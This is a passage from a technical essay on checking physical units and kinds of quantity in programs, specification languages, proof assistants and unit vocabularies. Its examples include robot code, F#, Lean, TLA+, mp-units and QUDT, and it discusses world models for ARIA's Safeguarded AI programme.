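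Guessing units also causes errors. Phys raised several false alarms over variables that programmers had used for both a forward speed and a turning speed. SA4U sometimes mistook metres for centimetres, and it did not recognise every function that converts units. Its false alarm rate was 38 per cent, but the sample of five files is too small for that figure to mean much. None of these studies could measure what share of all unit errors its tool had found, since nobody knows how many there were. In a test on six known bugs, SA4U caught five and missed one because it mistook a multiplication for a conversion.

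A "correct report" in the table for Phriky or Phys means that the units are inconsistent, but the robot may still behave correctly. Ore and colleagues showed eight of Phriky's findings to researchers at robotics laboratories and asked whether each was a problem. Of the 80 answers, 45 were "yes", 27 "maybe" and 8 "no". Only ten people took part, so this is only preliminary evidence.

Canelas, Tabor and colleagues, in *Is it a Bug?* (2024), examined 180 mismatches that Phys had reported in robot code. Some were mistakes, such as a typing error that put a change of angle where a rate of turning belonged, which could make a robot turn sharply without warning. Others were deliberate shortcuts, such as using one constant, 0.1, as the limit for both forward speed and turning speed. Canelas and colleagues attribute a further group to standard methods in robotics, and argue that false alarms about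 these make developers distrust the tools.

Canelas and colleagues' main example of a standard method is a robot that steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. The code sets the left wheel's speed to the forward speed minus the turning rate, which subtracts radians per second from metres per second. This mismatch is avoidable, although they call it inevitable. Multiplying the turning rate by half the distance between the wheels gives a speed, which can then be subtracted. If the wheels are half a metre apart and the robot should move forward at 1 m/s while turning at 1 radian per second, the left wheel should run at 0.75 m/s. The shortcut gives 0, and the robot turns four times as fast as it should. A programmer may have allowed for this elsewhere in the code. If not, the alarm has revealed a missing quantity that matters to anyone who reuses the code on a wider robot.

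The example also shows that a strict dimension checker cannot distinguish radians from degrees or from a plain number, because an angle is the ratio of two lengths, an arc and a radius, and so has dimension (0, 0, 0). Phriky treats a radian as a plain number in multiplication but reports an error if a program adds it to a different unit, and Phys treats radians and degrees as different units. These choices are sensible, but they go beyond dimensional analysis.

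### The burden of declaring units

Languages and libraries that check declared units have existed for decades, but few programmers use them. Among the 213 robot systems that Ore and colleagues examined, three used the main C++ library for units and none used a language with units built in. *SA4U* reports that popular open-source drone firmware does not use unit libraries. The usual explanation is that programmers must annotate every variable, which *SA4U* calls a major drawback. Inference reduces this work, as the controller example showed, but it still needs some declarations. Without enough of them, many of the equations have a family of solutions, and the checker finds no inconsistency.

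For large programs that already exist, guessing units is probably the only practical option. SA4U can analyse ArduPilot's almost 850,000 lines of code in 37 minutes, and nobody is likely to annotate that much code by hand. But a safety specification and its world model may share only a few dozen variables, and the people writing them can declare each variable's unit when they introduce it.

Guessing units is also less suitable there. Phys treats any variable whose name ends in "position" as being in metres, which is not always true in drone firmware. A human reviewer who reads v ≤ 30 as a motorway speed limit makes the same kind of assumption. A checker that infers the units in both documents from variable names may assign both the same wrong unit and report that they agree.

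## Which specification and modelling languages carry units?

Some programming, modelling and proof languages let authors declare units, but most input notations for automated verifiers do not. This is partly deliberate, because computer scientists disagree about whether a specification language should have types at all.

### Units in programming and engineering languages

F#, a programming language from Microsoft, includes unit types of the sort that Kennedy developed. The programmer declares each unit and writes it in angle brackets after a number:

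```
[<Measure>] type m
[<Measure>] type s
[<Measure>] type km
[<Measure>] type h

let withinLimit (v: float<m/s>) = v <= 30.0<km/h>
```

The compiler rejects the last line because v is in metres per second and the limit is in kilometres per hour, the same mismatch as in the speeding car example. It would also reject 30.0 without a unit. To make the line compile, the author has to multiply v by 3.6 and give the 3.6 its own unit, (kilometres per hour) per (metre per second). The compiler can't check that 3.6 is the right number because the declarations don't relate kilometres to metres. The compiler discards the units after checking them, so the running program handles plain numbers.

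Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems, makes the unit an attribute of a variable, as in `Real v(unit="m/s")`. A second attribute sets the display unit, so a user can read a speed in kilometres per hour while the equations use metres per second. The Modelica standard defines how to write units but has left most of the checking to simulation tools, so the same model may pass in one tool and produce a warning in another.

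In Simulink, engineers draw a control system as blocks joined by lines. In 2012, Owre, Saha and Shankar presented DimSim, a dimension checker for these diagrams. The user declares the dimensions of some signals, and DimSim turns each block into equations between dimension vectors and solves them one subsystem at a time. If the equations conflict, it reports a smallest set of equations that cannot all hold, which helps the engineer find the faulty block. It also reports signals whose dimensions the declarations do not determine. DimSim tracks dimensions but not units. Simulink now lets users attach units to the inputs and outputs of blocks.

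SysML v2, which the Object Management Group adopted in 2025, is a language for describing a whole product, including its parts, interfaces and requirements. Its standard library contains the international system of quantities and units, so an author can state a limit as a speed of 30 km/h. But verifiers don't usually read SysML models, so someone has to translate the requirement into another notation first, and the unit can be lost.

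### Units inside a proof

Specification languages are closer to the verifier. In the 1990s, Hayes and Mahony proposed units for one of them, Z. *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL* (Foster and Wolff, 2023) describes their main innovation as an operation that combines a number type with a dimension to give a quantity type. No tool implemented it, so readers had to check the units themselves.

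In 2013, Krings and Leuschel took a different approach for B, a language that engineers have used to specify railway control software. The modeller writes units in special comments. ProB, a tool that explores the behaviour of B models, then runs the model with units in place of numbers, infers the missing units and reports conflicts. Proofs about the model still use plain numbers without units.

Foster and Wolff put units into the statements that people prove. They worked in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof its user writes. Their type for a quantity has three parts: the kind of number, the dimension and the system of units. Two lines show the effect:

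```
20 *Q metre :: ℝ[L, SI]
20 *Q metre = 30 *Q pound
```

The first line declares 20 metres as a real-valued length in the SI system. Isabelle rejects the second line as a type error before anyone tries to prove it. The system of units is also part of the type, so the author must apply a conversion function before equating a length in yards with a length in metres.

Unlike F#, Isabelle supports reasoning about conversion factors, which type checking alone doesn't verify. For example, Foster and Wolff's introduction gives 30 pounds as about 9.07 kilograms. The correct figure is 13.6; 9.07 is the figure for 20 pounds. The statement passes the type check because both quantities are masses, but it can't be proved because it is false.

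Bobbin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover*, built a similar library for Lean, another proof assistant. In their library, a physical variable is a number whose type records its dimension and enforces the usual rules for arithmetic. The number 1 means one metre for a length but one oscillation of the caesium-133 atom for a time, so the library defines the second as 9,192,631,770 oscillations. An author who builds every quantity from named units can ignore this detail. A speed limit of 30 km/h would then equal 8.33 metres per second, and a verifier would refute the claim that the car's controller respects it.

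Writing F = ma in this library produces an error. The left side has the dimension "force" and the right side "mass times acceleration", and Lean does not treat the two as the same type without a proof that they are equal. Bobbin and colleagues provide an arrow symbol that the user puts in front of an expression to make Lean search for this proof. The search succeeded in every case they tried. Isabelle has the same difficulty, because it treats L·T⁻¹ and T⁻¹·L as different types until someone shows that they are equivalent.

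Powers are harder, since the dimension of xⁿ depends on the value of n. Lean can express this because it has dependent types, which can refer to values. Isabelle lacks dependent types, so Foster and Wolff define a fixed number of powers instead. *Types, equations, dimensions and the Pi theorem* (Botta and Jansson, 2023) also uses dependent types, in Idris, to formalise dimensional analysis.

Once Lean has accepted the dimensions in a statement, what remains is an ordinary proof about numbers. Bobbin and colleagues' example is a standard formula for the energy between two molecules at distance r:

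V = 4ε((σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶)

Here ε is an energy and σ is a length. The ratio σ/r has no dimension, so Lean accepts the subtraction of its powers, and the full expression is an energy. They also prove that this energy is zero when r equals σ, since both powers are then 1.

The library still allows some unit errors. An author can write a bare number, ⟨30⟩, where the library expects a speed, and Lean will accept it as 30 metres per caesium oscillation. That is about 920 times the speed of light, so a proof that a car stays below that limit would be worthless.

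The library's definition of the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy, shows a second weakness. The constant's unit is kg·m²/(s²·K), as a table in the same paper correctly states, but the Lean definition omits the kilogram. The constant's declared dimension also omits mass. Lean accepts the definition because the type check only compares the formula with the declared dimension, and both contain the same error. The error would come to light when someone multiplied the constant by a temperature and declared the result an energy.

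Lean has no single standard for units yet. Reservoir's *Lean units* describes a library that can tie a quantity to either a unit or a dimension. Terence Tao says in *physical units*, a discussion among Lean users (Walck, Tooby-Smith and Tao, 2025), that he wrote another library "for fun". Maintenance is also a problem. The package page for Bobbin and colleagues' library, ATOMSLab's *LeanDimensionalAnalysis*, listed failed builds on several versions of Lean in autumn 2025, weeks after their paper appeared.

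AI may reduce the labour involved. The acknowledgements of *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* credit Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with much of the work of formalising the calculus in Lean. They also say that reviews repeatedly found gaps between what the text claimed and what the proofs showed.

### Notations with plain numbers

Four widely used notations have no units for the quantities they describe.

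| Notation | Main use | How it treats numbers |
|---|---|---|
| TLA+ | Designs of distributed systems | Numbers are members of sets, and variables have no types |
| Signal temporal logic | Requirements on signals over time, such as "v stays below 30 for 5 seconds" | Signals are real-valued; some tools accept units for time, but not for the signals |
| SMT-LIB 2.7 (2025) | Input to automated solvers | Types include integers, reals and several machine formats |
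| PDDL 3.1 (2008) | Planning problems | Objects can have types, but quantities such as fuel are plain numbers |

TLA+ takes its data structures from a variant of standard set theory (Merz, *The Specification Language TLA+*). A later version added notation for proofs but no types. Signal temporal logic is a mathematical logic with no official standard, and each tool has its own syntax. In PDDL, a type check can stop a planner from loading a city onto a truck, but not from adding litres to kilometres.

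Authors work around the gap with names such as `speed_kmh`, or with a comment at the top of the file stating that all values are in SI units. The verifier ignores both. SMT-LIB lets an author define "Speed" as another name for the real numbers, but the solver treats the two names as the same type, so it accepts adding a Speed to a Temperature defined in the same way. An author can instead declare Speed as a new type, but then addition and comparison need further definitions.

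The limits of a tool can also introduce a unit that nobody planned. TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, handles whole numbers but not decimals. To check the car's controller, v_next = 0.9v + 3, an author might store the speed in millimetres per second and write

V_next = (9V + 30,000) ÷ 10

with rounding. The limit of 30 metres per second then has to become 30,000, and the intended limit of 30 km/h has to become 8,333. Someone who later adds a requirement to this model has to know about the scaling, which appears nowhere in the mathematics.

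### Should a specification language have types?

TLA+ has no types because its designer, Leslie Lamport, opposed them. In *Should Your Specification Language Be Typed?*, he and Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, agree that types do more good than harm in programming languages. But a specification is a piece of mathematics that nobody runs, and set theory already gives mathematics a simple foundation without types.

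Their case against types begins with formulas that are obviously true but that a type checker rejects. Suppose the natural numbers index an array A, and i and j are natural numbers. A simple type checker rejects the statement "if i − j ≥ 0, then A[i − j] = A[i − j]" because i − j might be negative. The statement is allowed in set theory, where even an expression like 1/0 has some unknown value. A well-written theorem does not depend on that value.

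More powerful type systems accept the array formula by letting a type include a condition, such as "n is at least 0". Lamport and Paulson object that checking types can then require difficult proofs, and that the rules become complicated. In PVS, a proof assistant with such types, these rules had caused several bugs that made the logic unsound.

A type can also add an assumption that the author doesn't notice. For example, a system that repeatedly subtracts 1 from n can run forever if n is an integer. If the author declares n to be a natural number, its next value can't be negative, so the system can't take a step from zero. Lamport once overlooked this kind of assumption and wrote incorrect proofs for several algorithms.

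Physical quantities have the same problem. Tang and colleagues described an altitude as a non-negative number of metres above ground. This is a sensible check on a program's data. But in a specification language that works as Lamport and Paulson describe, it would prevent the model from representing an aircraft below ground level, so a proof that the aircraft never goes there would be worthless.

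Finally, Lamport and Paulson argue that types offer little in return, because the errors a type checker finds are mathematically trivial and anyone who writes a rigorous proof will find them anyway.

The best reply is a point they concede themselves, that type checking can catch errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, because people seldom verify large specifications. Type checking also helps automated provers. To show that (x + 1) + y = y + (x + 1), an untyped prover may first have to establish that x + 1 is a number, which a type checker works out automatically. A teacher who answered Lamport's original note, in *Re: Types Considered Harmful*, reported that students without a type checker would hand in anything "filled with lots of neat symbols". With one, they revised their Z specifications until most were pretty good. This is only one teacher's experience, but it concerns people less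 expert than Lamport, as most people who write specifications are.

A rigorous proof can miss a unit error. The proof about the speeding car went through despite one, and ordinary types would not have caught it, because the speed and the limit would both have been real numbers.

Set theory can represent units without types. An author could define a quantity as a pair, such as (30, km/h), and define comparison only for pairs with the same unit. A formula comparing metres per second with kilometres per hour would then be legal, like one that divides by zero, but nobody could prove anything useful from it. Whether the variables stand for quantities or bare numbers therefore matters more here than whether the language is typed. The advantage of types is that the author learns of a mistake without having to attempt a proof.

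Lamport and Paulson suggested a compromise, in which users add optional type annotations to an untyped language and a separate tool checks them. In 1999 they considered building such a tool a research project. Apalache, a newer model checker for TLA+, reads type annotations from comments. It has types for integers, sets and records but none for units, although the approach could presumably support them.

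### Languages for guaranteed-safe AI

ARIA hopes its Safeguarded AI programme will help organisations use AI in energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials. World models for these fields will contain many physical quantities, but the modelling tools the programme had described by September 2026 do not have unit types.

The programme is investing in a language called stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets, or SDCPNs. A Petri net describes a process, such as a tanker leaving a depot, as tokens that move between places. In an SDCPN, the tokens also carry data, they can move after random delays, and differential equations can change the data continuously. According to ARIA SgAI Notebook's *SDCPNs* (2026), two researchers at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory developed the language in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions.

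Each place in the net has a "colour set" that defines the type of data its tokens carry, which could naturally include units. Petrinaut, the programme's editor for these nets, offers only basic types. *H-6519* (kube, May 2026) proposed adding integers, true-or-false values and identifiers to the existing real numbers. None of these types records a unit, and the simulator stores them all as floating-point numbers.

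The tutorial examples in ARIA SgAI Notebook suggest why units would be useful. One models a supplier of liquid gases. A customer's tank holds up to 54 "units" of liquid, and a relief valve opens when the pressure reaches 8 "units". The types would not stop a specification from comparing the amount of liquid with the pressure.

The same example describes the firing rate λ, which sets how soon an event tends to happen, as "the average delay per hour". The average delay is 1/λ, so a tanker with a rate of 1/6 per hour takes six hours on average. A modeller who took the description literally and entered 6 would get an average journey of ten minutes, and the simulation would show far fewer customers running out of gas. A dimension check would reject the mistake, since a delay is measured in hours and a rate in events per hour.

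Another formula in the tutorial models how food loses freshness at a storage temperature T:

dx = −k e^(−T/20) dt

A unit check would make the author give the 20 a unit, and so choose a temperature scale. At 5 degrees Celsius, the rate of loss is 0.78k. If another part of the model supplied the same temperature as 278 kelvin, the rate would be less than a millionth of k, and the food would keep almost indefinitely. But the formula also contains an error that no unit check could find. According to the accompanying text, warmth speeds up the loss, but the minus sign in the exponent makes warmth slow it down.

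The programme is also funding alifib, an experimental language and proof assistant in which programs are diagrams. It has no built-in unit types either. Users define their own building blocks, and the checker verifies that the pieces of a diagram fit together. A user could probably define separate connections for metres and feet, so that the checker would reject any diagram that joined them.

HASH, which develops Petrinaut, already has unit types in another product. *Convertible Data Types* (2025) describes HASH's data platform, which stores lengths in centimetres, feet and other units and converts between them automatically. *Custom Data Types* (2025) explains that users can also define their own types, and HASH maintains a public registry of semantic types. Petrinaut is available inside this platform, so the main task may be to connect it to the platform's types.

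Adding units would be easier now than later. The ARIA SgAI Notebook describes formal guarantees for models with continuous quantities as an open research problem, so few proofs yet depend on how these models represent a temperature or a pressure.

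## What if two quantities share a unit but mean different things?

A unit gives a number's scale but not what the number measures. Suppose a specification limits the energy that a robot's joint delivers in one movement to 50 newton metres, which is an unusual but correct way to write 50 joules. The model outputs the joint's torque, or turning force, as 10 newton metres. The units match and 10 is less than 50, so the check passes. But if the joint makes a full turn at that torque, it delivers 10 × 2π, or about 63, joules, which is over the limit.

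Hertz and becquerels both mean "per second". The International System of Units (SI) reserves hertz for periodic events and becquerels for radioactive decay, which is random. A 50 Hz clock ticks every 20 milliseconds, but a 50 Bq source only averages 50 decays per second. About one gap between decays in seven is longer than 40 milliseconds, so a program that relies on regular events would fail with such a source.

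Grays and sieverts are both joules per kilogram. The gray measures the radiation energy that tissue absorbs, while the sievert also accounts for how harmful the radiation is. For X-rays the two numbers are equal, but for alpha particles the dose in sieverts is 20 times the dose in grays. If a specification allows 0.02 sieverts and the model predicts 0.005 grays of alpha radiation, a check that compares only the numbers will pass, although the dose is 0.1 sieverts, five times the limit. One existing units library, Au, leaves out the sievert so that nobody can confuse it with the gray, according to *Quantities and units library* (Pusz, Berner and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to add units to the C++ programming language.

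Angles cause similar trouble because the SI treats the radian as equal to 1. Motor speeds of 50 revolutions per second and 50 radians per second can both be written as 50 s⁻¹, but the first is 2π times the second.

### Can anyone define kinds sharply?

Metrologists separate such quantities by kind. Under *kind of quantity*, JCGM's International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) treats quantities as the same kind if people can order them by magnitude. Diameter, circumference and wavelength are all of the kind "length", and heat, kinetic energy and potential energy are all of the kind "energy".

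The definition is nearly circular, since its only reason for separating torque from energy is convention. It has the same problem with heat capacity and entropy, both measured in joules per kelvin.

*A Theory of Conversion Relations for Prefixed Units of Measure* (2022) argues that dimensions are too coarse to separate such quantities, since a converter that relies on them will turn newton metres of torque into joules of work. But it also argues that the official account of kinds of quantity is too vague to replace dimensions in a program. The account does not settle whether quantities of different kinds can share a unit or, if they can, what algebra they should follow.

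Metrologists also disagree about terminology. Flater (2019), in *Defining ‘kind of quantity’*, argues that the VIM definition misses what people in the field have historically meant by the term, most of which the word "quantity" has absorbed. Mari, in *On (kinds of) quantities*, finds the line between "quantity" and "kind of quantity" partly arbitrary. A draft of the VIM's fourth edition from BIPM, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, had separate entries for a general quantity, such as length, and an individual one, such as the length of a particular table. ISO wanted two distinct words, "measure" and "quantity". According to the comments BIPM published, the drafters refused and wrote a single definition to cover both.

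Even the standard example, work and torque, is disputed. *Magnitudes Reborn* (2019) denies that they are different kinds. If a force f acts at distance ℓ and θ is the angle between them, the work is fℓ cos θ and the size of the torque is fℓ sin θ, both in newton metres. On this view, the difference is that torque has a direction, so it is a vector and work is not. A checker that tracked vectors could then distinguish them without any notion of kind. But many programs store the torque on a fixed axle as a single number, which such a checker could not distinguish from work.

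*The role of unit systems in expressing and testing the laws of nature* (2019) points to another solution, which is to make angle a base quantity like length or time. Torque would then be in joules per radian, and multiplying it by an angle in radians would give joules. An ordinary dimension check would catch the robot joint's mismatch. However, familiar formulas would need changing. For example, multiplying a radius by an angle to get an arc's length would give metre-radians unless the formula included a constant to cancel the radians. Making angle a base quantity also wouldn't separate grays from sieverts.

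The dispute is less of a problem when checking a specification against a model, because the two authors can use an arbitrary boundary between kinds as long as they use the same one. Vocabularies such as QUDT and ISO 80000 provide identifiers for kinds that both authors can cite.

### A separate type for each meaning

The simplest remedy is a wrapper type, which stores an ordinary number under a name of its own. 97 Things Every X Should Know's *Prefer Domain-Specific Types to Primitive Types*, a short essay for programmers, recommends the practice and praises Ada, a language for safety-critical software, for supporting it. In Ada, the robot joint's two quantities could be:

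```
type Torque is new Float;   -- newton metres
type Energy is new Float;   -- joules

T : Torque := 10.0;
Limit : Energy := 50.0;
```

The compiler rejects the comparison `T <= Limit`, even though both types store the same sort of number. (The essay's own example is Mars Climate Orbiter, which is a less convincing one, since the faulty number passed between programs in a plain file.)

Wrapper types don't handle multiplication well. In Ada, a Torque times a Torque is another Torque, which is wrong even by dimensional analysis. A library can combine wrappers with dimensions, but the kind of quantity a product represents is still unclear, because a force times a distance may be either a torque or an energy.

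*A Discipline of Programming with Quantities* proposes that programmers put such multiplications inside functions whose result has a declared kind. A function called `work` would take a torque and an angle and return an energy. Given 10 newton metres and a full turn, it would return 62.8 joules, which the program could properly compare with the limit of 50 joules. The compiler would accept the declared kind without checking it, so the programmer would have to get the physics right once, when writing the function.

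### Hierarchies of kinds

Separate names are too strict when one quantity is a special case of another. A radius is a length, and a function that accepts any length should accept a radius. The C++ library mp-units handles this by arranging quantities in a tree. In its tree for lengths, width and height are branches of length, and radius is a branch of width. The tree determines which conversions the compiler allows:

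| Conversion | Reasoning | What the programmer has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Radius to width, or width to length | Every radius is a width, and every width is a length | Nothing |
| Length to width | Some lengths are not widths | An explicit conversion |
| Width to height | A width is never a height, but both are lengths | A special cast, which overrides the usual rules |
| Time to length | They have nothing in common | No conversion is possible |

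Quantities of the same kind can be added, and the sum belongs to their nearest common ancestor. A width plus a height is therefore a length, and the program can't use it as a width without an explicit conversion.

The library also checks the quantities in a product. Gravitational potential energy is mass times gravitational acceleration times height, and the compiler reports an error if the programmer supplies a width instead of a height. The library doesn't accept potential energy where kinetic energy is required, but it allows the two to be added to give mechanical energy. Frequency and radioactive activity belong to separate trees, so adding hertz to becquerels is an error. *Systems of quantities*, part of the library's documentation, gives the example of fuel consumption, which is a volume divided by a distance and so has the dimension of an area, but shouldn't be added to an area.

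This level of checking is rare. In *Torque not Work, Representing Kinds of Quantities*, McKeever found many tools that check units but none that handle kinds. Pusz and colleagues, who include the creator of mp-units, describe mp-units as the only C++ library that handles kinds. They say users have reported that hierarchies prevent serious bugs, such as a flight computer receiving the forward speed where it expects the rate of descent. This is the developers' own account and gives no counts, so it is weaker evidence than the surveys of robot code. But at a 2026 meeting in Croydon, 34 members of the C++ standards committee's library group saw value in such fine distinctions, three were neutral and none disagreed. The vote was on the proposal's direction, not its adoption.

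The hierarchy doesn't catch every mismatch. A value written as `5 * m` has a unit but no named quantity, so the compiler accepts it as either a width or a height, and someone who swaps two such values gets no error. The library also lets a program add the slope of a ramp (metres divided by metres) to the drift of a clock (microseconds divided by hours), because both are plain numbers.

### Points and differences

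A date and a number of days have the same dimension, but they obey different rules. Python's standard date type shows how:

```
date(2026, 3, 7) - date(2026, 3, 5)   # two days
date(2026, 3, 7) + date(2026, 3, 5)   # error
```

A date is a point on a scale, and two days is a difference between points. Subtracting one point from another gives a difference. Adding a difference to a point gives another point, and adding two differences gives another difference, but adding two points is an error.

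The reason is that a scale's zero is a matter of choice. If someone moves the zero so that every point's value rises by c, then

(p + c) − (q + c) = p − q

and the difference stays the same. The sum of two points rises by 2c, so it is neither a point, which would rise by c, nor a difference, which wouldn't change. These rules do for changes of zero what Kennedy's typing rules do for changes of scale.

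Temperatures need both sorts of type, because a temperature and a temperature difference convert differently. Suppose a specification lets a battery warm by at most 5 degrees Celsius, which is a rise of 9 degrees Fahrenheit. If a programmer converts the limit with the usual formula for temperatures, which multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32, it becomes a rise of 41 degrees Fahrenheit. Both values are in degrees Fahrenheit, so a unit check would accept either.

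Altitudes have the same problem because countries measure them from different sea levels. Germany uses sea level at Amsterdam, and Switzerland uses the Mediterranean, which is 27 centimetres lower. The engineers of a bridge at Laufenburg, on the border between the two countries, knew this but applied the correction in the wrong direction, so the two sides differed in height by 54 centimetres.

Pusz and colleagues turn this case into a program with invented altitudes. The bridge should be at 330 metres on the German scale, and the ground on the Swiss side is at 298 metres on the Swiss scale. Subtracting the plain numbers gives a Swiss pillar 32 metres tall. But 298 metres on the Swiss scale is 297.73 metres on the German one, so the pillar has to be 32.27 metres tall. In mp-units, the programmer defines the Swiss zero once, as Amsterdam's sea level minus 27 centimetres, and the library applies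 the correction whenever a calculation uses both scales. A programmer who typed plus 27 in that definition would repeat the builders' mistake throughout the program without causing a type error.

No constant offset connects altitude above sea level with altitude above the ground, since the ground rises and falls. An aircraft at 500 metres above sea level is only 50 metres above a 450-metre hill. If a specification requires at least 100 metres above the ground and the model holds altitude above sea level, the aircraft passes the check. The hierarchy of kinds is no help here, because both are simply altitudes. With mp-units, a programmer can declare two unrelated zeros, and the compiler will then refuse to compare the altitudes until someone writes a conversion that looks up the height of the terrain. (The zero point is only one part of a reference frame, which also has axes.)

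### Real-world types

A value's kind, unit and zero point still leave out a good deal, such as how closely the stored number matches the real value. In *Your program is more complicated than you think*, a talk on software for physical systems, Knight (2016) argued that such software must obey constraints inherited from the real world, which make its meaning far more complex than most engineers realise. Knight had developed "real-world types" with Xiang and Sullivan to record what each value in a program stands for. These types implement the interpreted formalism, which pairs code with an explicit interpretation.

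An engineer defines a type for each sort of value and lists its relevant properties. For an altitude, these might include the unit, the zero point and the likely measurement error. The engineer assigns these types to the program's variables and writes rules for combining the types. One rule might be that an altitude above sea level minus the terrain's height above sea level gives an altitude above the ground. A checker reads the code without running it and reports operations that break the rules. If a programmer subtracted the terrain's height from an altitude that was already above the ground, the checker could report the mistake even though both numbers were in metres.

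Xiang, Knight and Sullivan built a prototype checker for Java, so developers could keep their existing language. They tried it on open-source programs of different sizes, including Kelpie, a flight planner for the FlightGear simulator. The checker found previously unrecognised errors in several real systems. This is good evidence that ordinary code contains such errors and that checking it against documented meanings can expose them. It is weaker evidence of what other teams could expect, since the inventors of a method are usually its most skilled users. Preparing the types and rules also takes work, although Xiang later developed a tool that automates much of it.

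### Who decides when a conversion is legitimate?

Finer types catch more errors but also reject more correct code. The average of two temperatures is a sensible temperature, but the compiler rejects the obvious formula, (p + q) / 2, because it adds two points. The programmer has to write p + (q − p) / 2 instead. Each such workaround is minor, but they accumulate. Pusz and colleagues considered making it an error to add a width to a height. In their experience, this leaves code "so cluttered with casts that it nearly renders the library unusable". They allow the addition, partly for this reason and partly because the metrology standards treat the two as comparable.

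Too many casts also make the types less safe, because programmers who write them constantly stop thinking about them. One of the proposal's examples uses "head", which is pressure expressed as the height of a column of liquid that would produce it. The example treats head of water and head of another fluid as separate kinds, so a program can't add 10 metres of water to 2 metres of the other fluid. But it can cast both to plain heights and add those, which gives 12 metres. If the other fluid is mercury, which is 13.6 times as dense as water, its 2 metres are equivalent to 27.2 metres of water, and the correct total is 37.2 metres of water.

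No general rule could determine which conversions the compiler should allow, because the answer can depend on the situation. Treating grays as sieverts is correct for X-rays but wrong by a factor of 20 for alpha particles. Somebody who understands the physics has to decide, and a type system can only ensure that they do so explicitly.

The extra effort is probably worthwhile for the few variables that a specification shares with its world model, because each conversion between kinds can come with a written reason. A reviewer can then check each conversion by asking, for example, whether the model really contains only X-rays. Coarser types may be enough inside the model, where one team writes all the equations.

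## Can shared vocabularies of units fix the meaning of a number?

Types no longer protect a value once it leaves the program that produced it, as with Mars Climate Orbiter's impulse values. A unit tag beside the number helps only if both programs read it the same way, and informal tags are often ambiguous. For example, "ounce" means 28.35 grams for flour but 31.10 grams for gold. Schadow and McDonald (2024), in *The Unified Code for Units of Measure*, point out that in an older international code "cd" could mean the candela, a unit of luminous intensity, or a hundredth of a day.

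A machine-readable vocabulary gives a unit an unambiguous code and a definition that a program can use in calculations. The main vocabularies do this well for units but are much less consistent about what a number measures.

### Four ways to record a force

Suppose a file has to record that a thruster pushes with a force of 4.4 newtons.

| System | What it is | How it records the force |
|---|---|---|
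| UCUM | A grammar for unit codes | 4.4 with the code `N`, which means the same as `kg.m/s2` |
| QUDT | An ontology, or network of linked definitions | 4.4 with a link to `unit:N`, which links to `quantitykind:Force` |
| ISO/IEC 80000 | An international standard written for people | F = 4.4 N, where F is the standard symbol for force |
| SI Reference Point | BIPM's digital version of the official description of the SI | 4.4 with a link to `units:newton`, which links to `quantities:FORC` |

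UCUM is Schadow and McDonald's code for units of measure, and its list of adopters includes HL7 and DICOM, two standards for exchanging medical data. It has a fixed list of symbols and a few rules for combining them, so it can express units that nobody has listed. A program reduces each unit's code to a number and a vector of exponents. Two codes with the same vector stand for units that can be converted into each other, and if the numbers also match, they stand for the same unit.

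UCUM's rules are strict, and people can misread them. UCUM reads units from left to right, so `J/kg.K` means joules per kilogram, multiplied by kelvins. The unit of specific heat has to be written `J/(kg.K)` or `J/kg/K`. UCUM also permits notes in curly braces, such as `kg{total}`, but programs must ignore them. Schadow and McDonald allowed these notes because chemists and doctors would otherwise have put them in the unit itself.

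QUDT grew out of a NASA project, according to the OPC Foundation's *C.2 QUDT syntax reference*, and holds over two thousand units. Each unit has a conversion multiplier, at least one quantity kind and a dimension vector. The vector for force is `A0E0L1I0M1H0T-2D0`, which gives length the exponent 1, mass 1 and time −2.

The digital vocabularies refer to ISO/IEC 80000 for the names, symbols and definitions of quantities. For example, QUDT links its entry for Celsius temperature to an ISO standard and to BIPM's identifier for the same quantity.

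The SI Reference Point has the most official standing of the digital vocabularies. Meynadier (2025), in *SI Reference Point Status*, shows its entry for the newton, which expresses the unit as kg·m·s⁻² and links to the 1948 resolution that defined it.

### How a program converts

To convert a force using QUDT's data, a program multiplies the value by the original unit's multiplier to get newtons, then divides by the target unit's multiplier. A pound-force has the multiplier 4.448, so 0.99 pounds-force is 4.4 newtons. QUDT needs only one multiplier for each of the 23 force units it lists, whereas a table covering every pair of units would need 253 factors.

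Temperatures also need an offset, because their scales have different zeros. QUDT's *unit:DEG_F* gives degrees Fahrenheit a multiplier of 5/9 and an offset of 459.67. A thermostat set to 72 °F is therefore at

(72 + 459.67) × 5/9 = 295.37 K

and subtracting 273.15 gives 22.2 °C. UCUM stores a pair of functions for such units instead, one for each direction.

Other sources arrange the same information differently. Simscape, a simulation tool from MathWorks, adds the offset after multiplying. EMMO, an ontology for materials science, converts in the opposite direction.

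| Source | Formula | Multiplier and offset for Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| QUDT | kelvins = (°F + offset) × multiplier | 5/9 and 459.67 |
| Simscape | °C = °F × multiplier + offset | 5/9 and −17.78 |
| EMMO | °F = kelvins × multiplier + offset | 9/5 and −459.67 |

A programmer who put QUDT's figures into EMMO's formula would convert 295.37 K to 624 °F. "Conversion multiplier" and "offset" are variables too, and two correct vocabularies can define them differently.

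Some software converts units without offsets. *Temperature unit*, a page in the manual for Lobster's data-exchange product, lists 273.15 as the base value of a degree Celsius and warns that temperature conversions give "meaningless results". If the program used this value as a factor, 20 °C would become 5,463 K.

Programs also have to leave out the offset when they convert a temperature difference, such as the limit on how much a battery may warm. A unit like degrees Celsius doesn't show whether a value is a temperature or a difference. The Wolfram Language has separate units for the two, and Wolfram's *Temperature Units* describes a warning when a user converts a Celsius or Fahrenheit temperature into a difference. COMSOL, which makes engineering simulation software, bases the conversion on the whole expression. Its software converts `100[degC]` to 373.15 K but applies no offset in `100[degC/K]`,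 so a 5-degree limit on warming, written `5[degC]`, would become 278.15 K. Separate units are safer because the author has to choose between a temperature and a difference.

### When a program should refuse

A program should refuse to convert when the answer depends on something the unit doesn't record. Some laboratories report blood glucose by mass, in milligrams per decilitre, and others by number of molecules, in millimoles per litre. For glucose, 90 mg/dL is 5.0 mmol/L. For cholesterol, 90 mg/dL is only 2.3 mmol/L, because cholesterol molecules are heavier. UCUM and QUDT both give the two units different dimensions, so a program that follows either will not convert between them unless given the substance.

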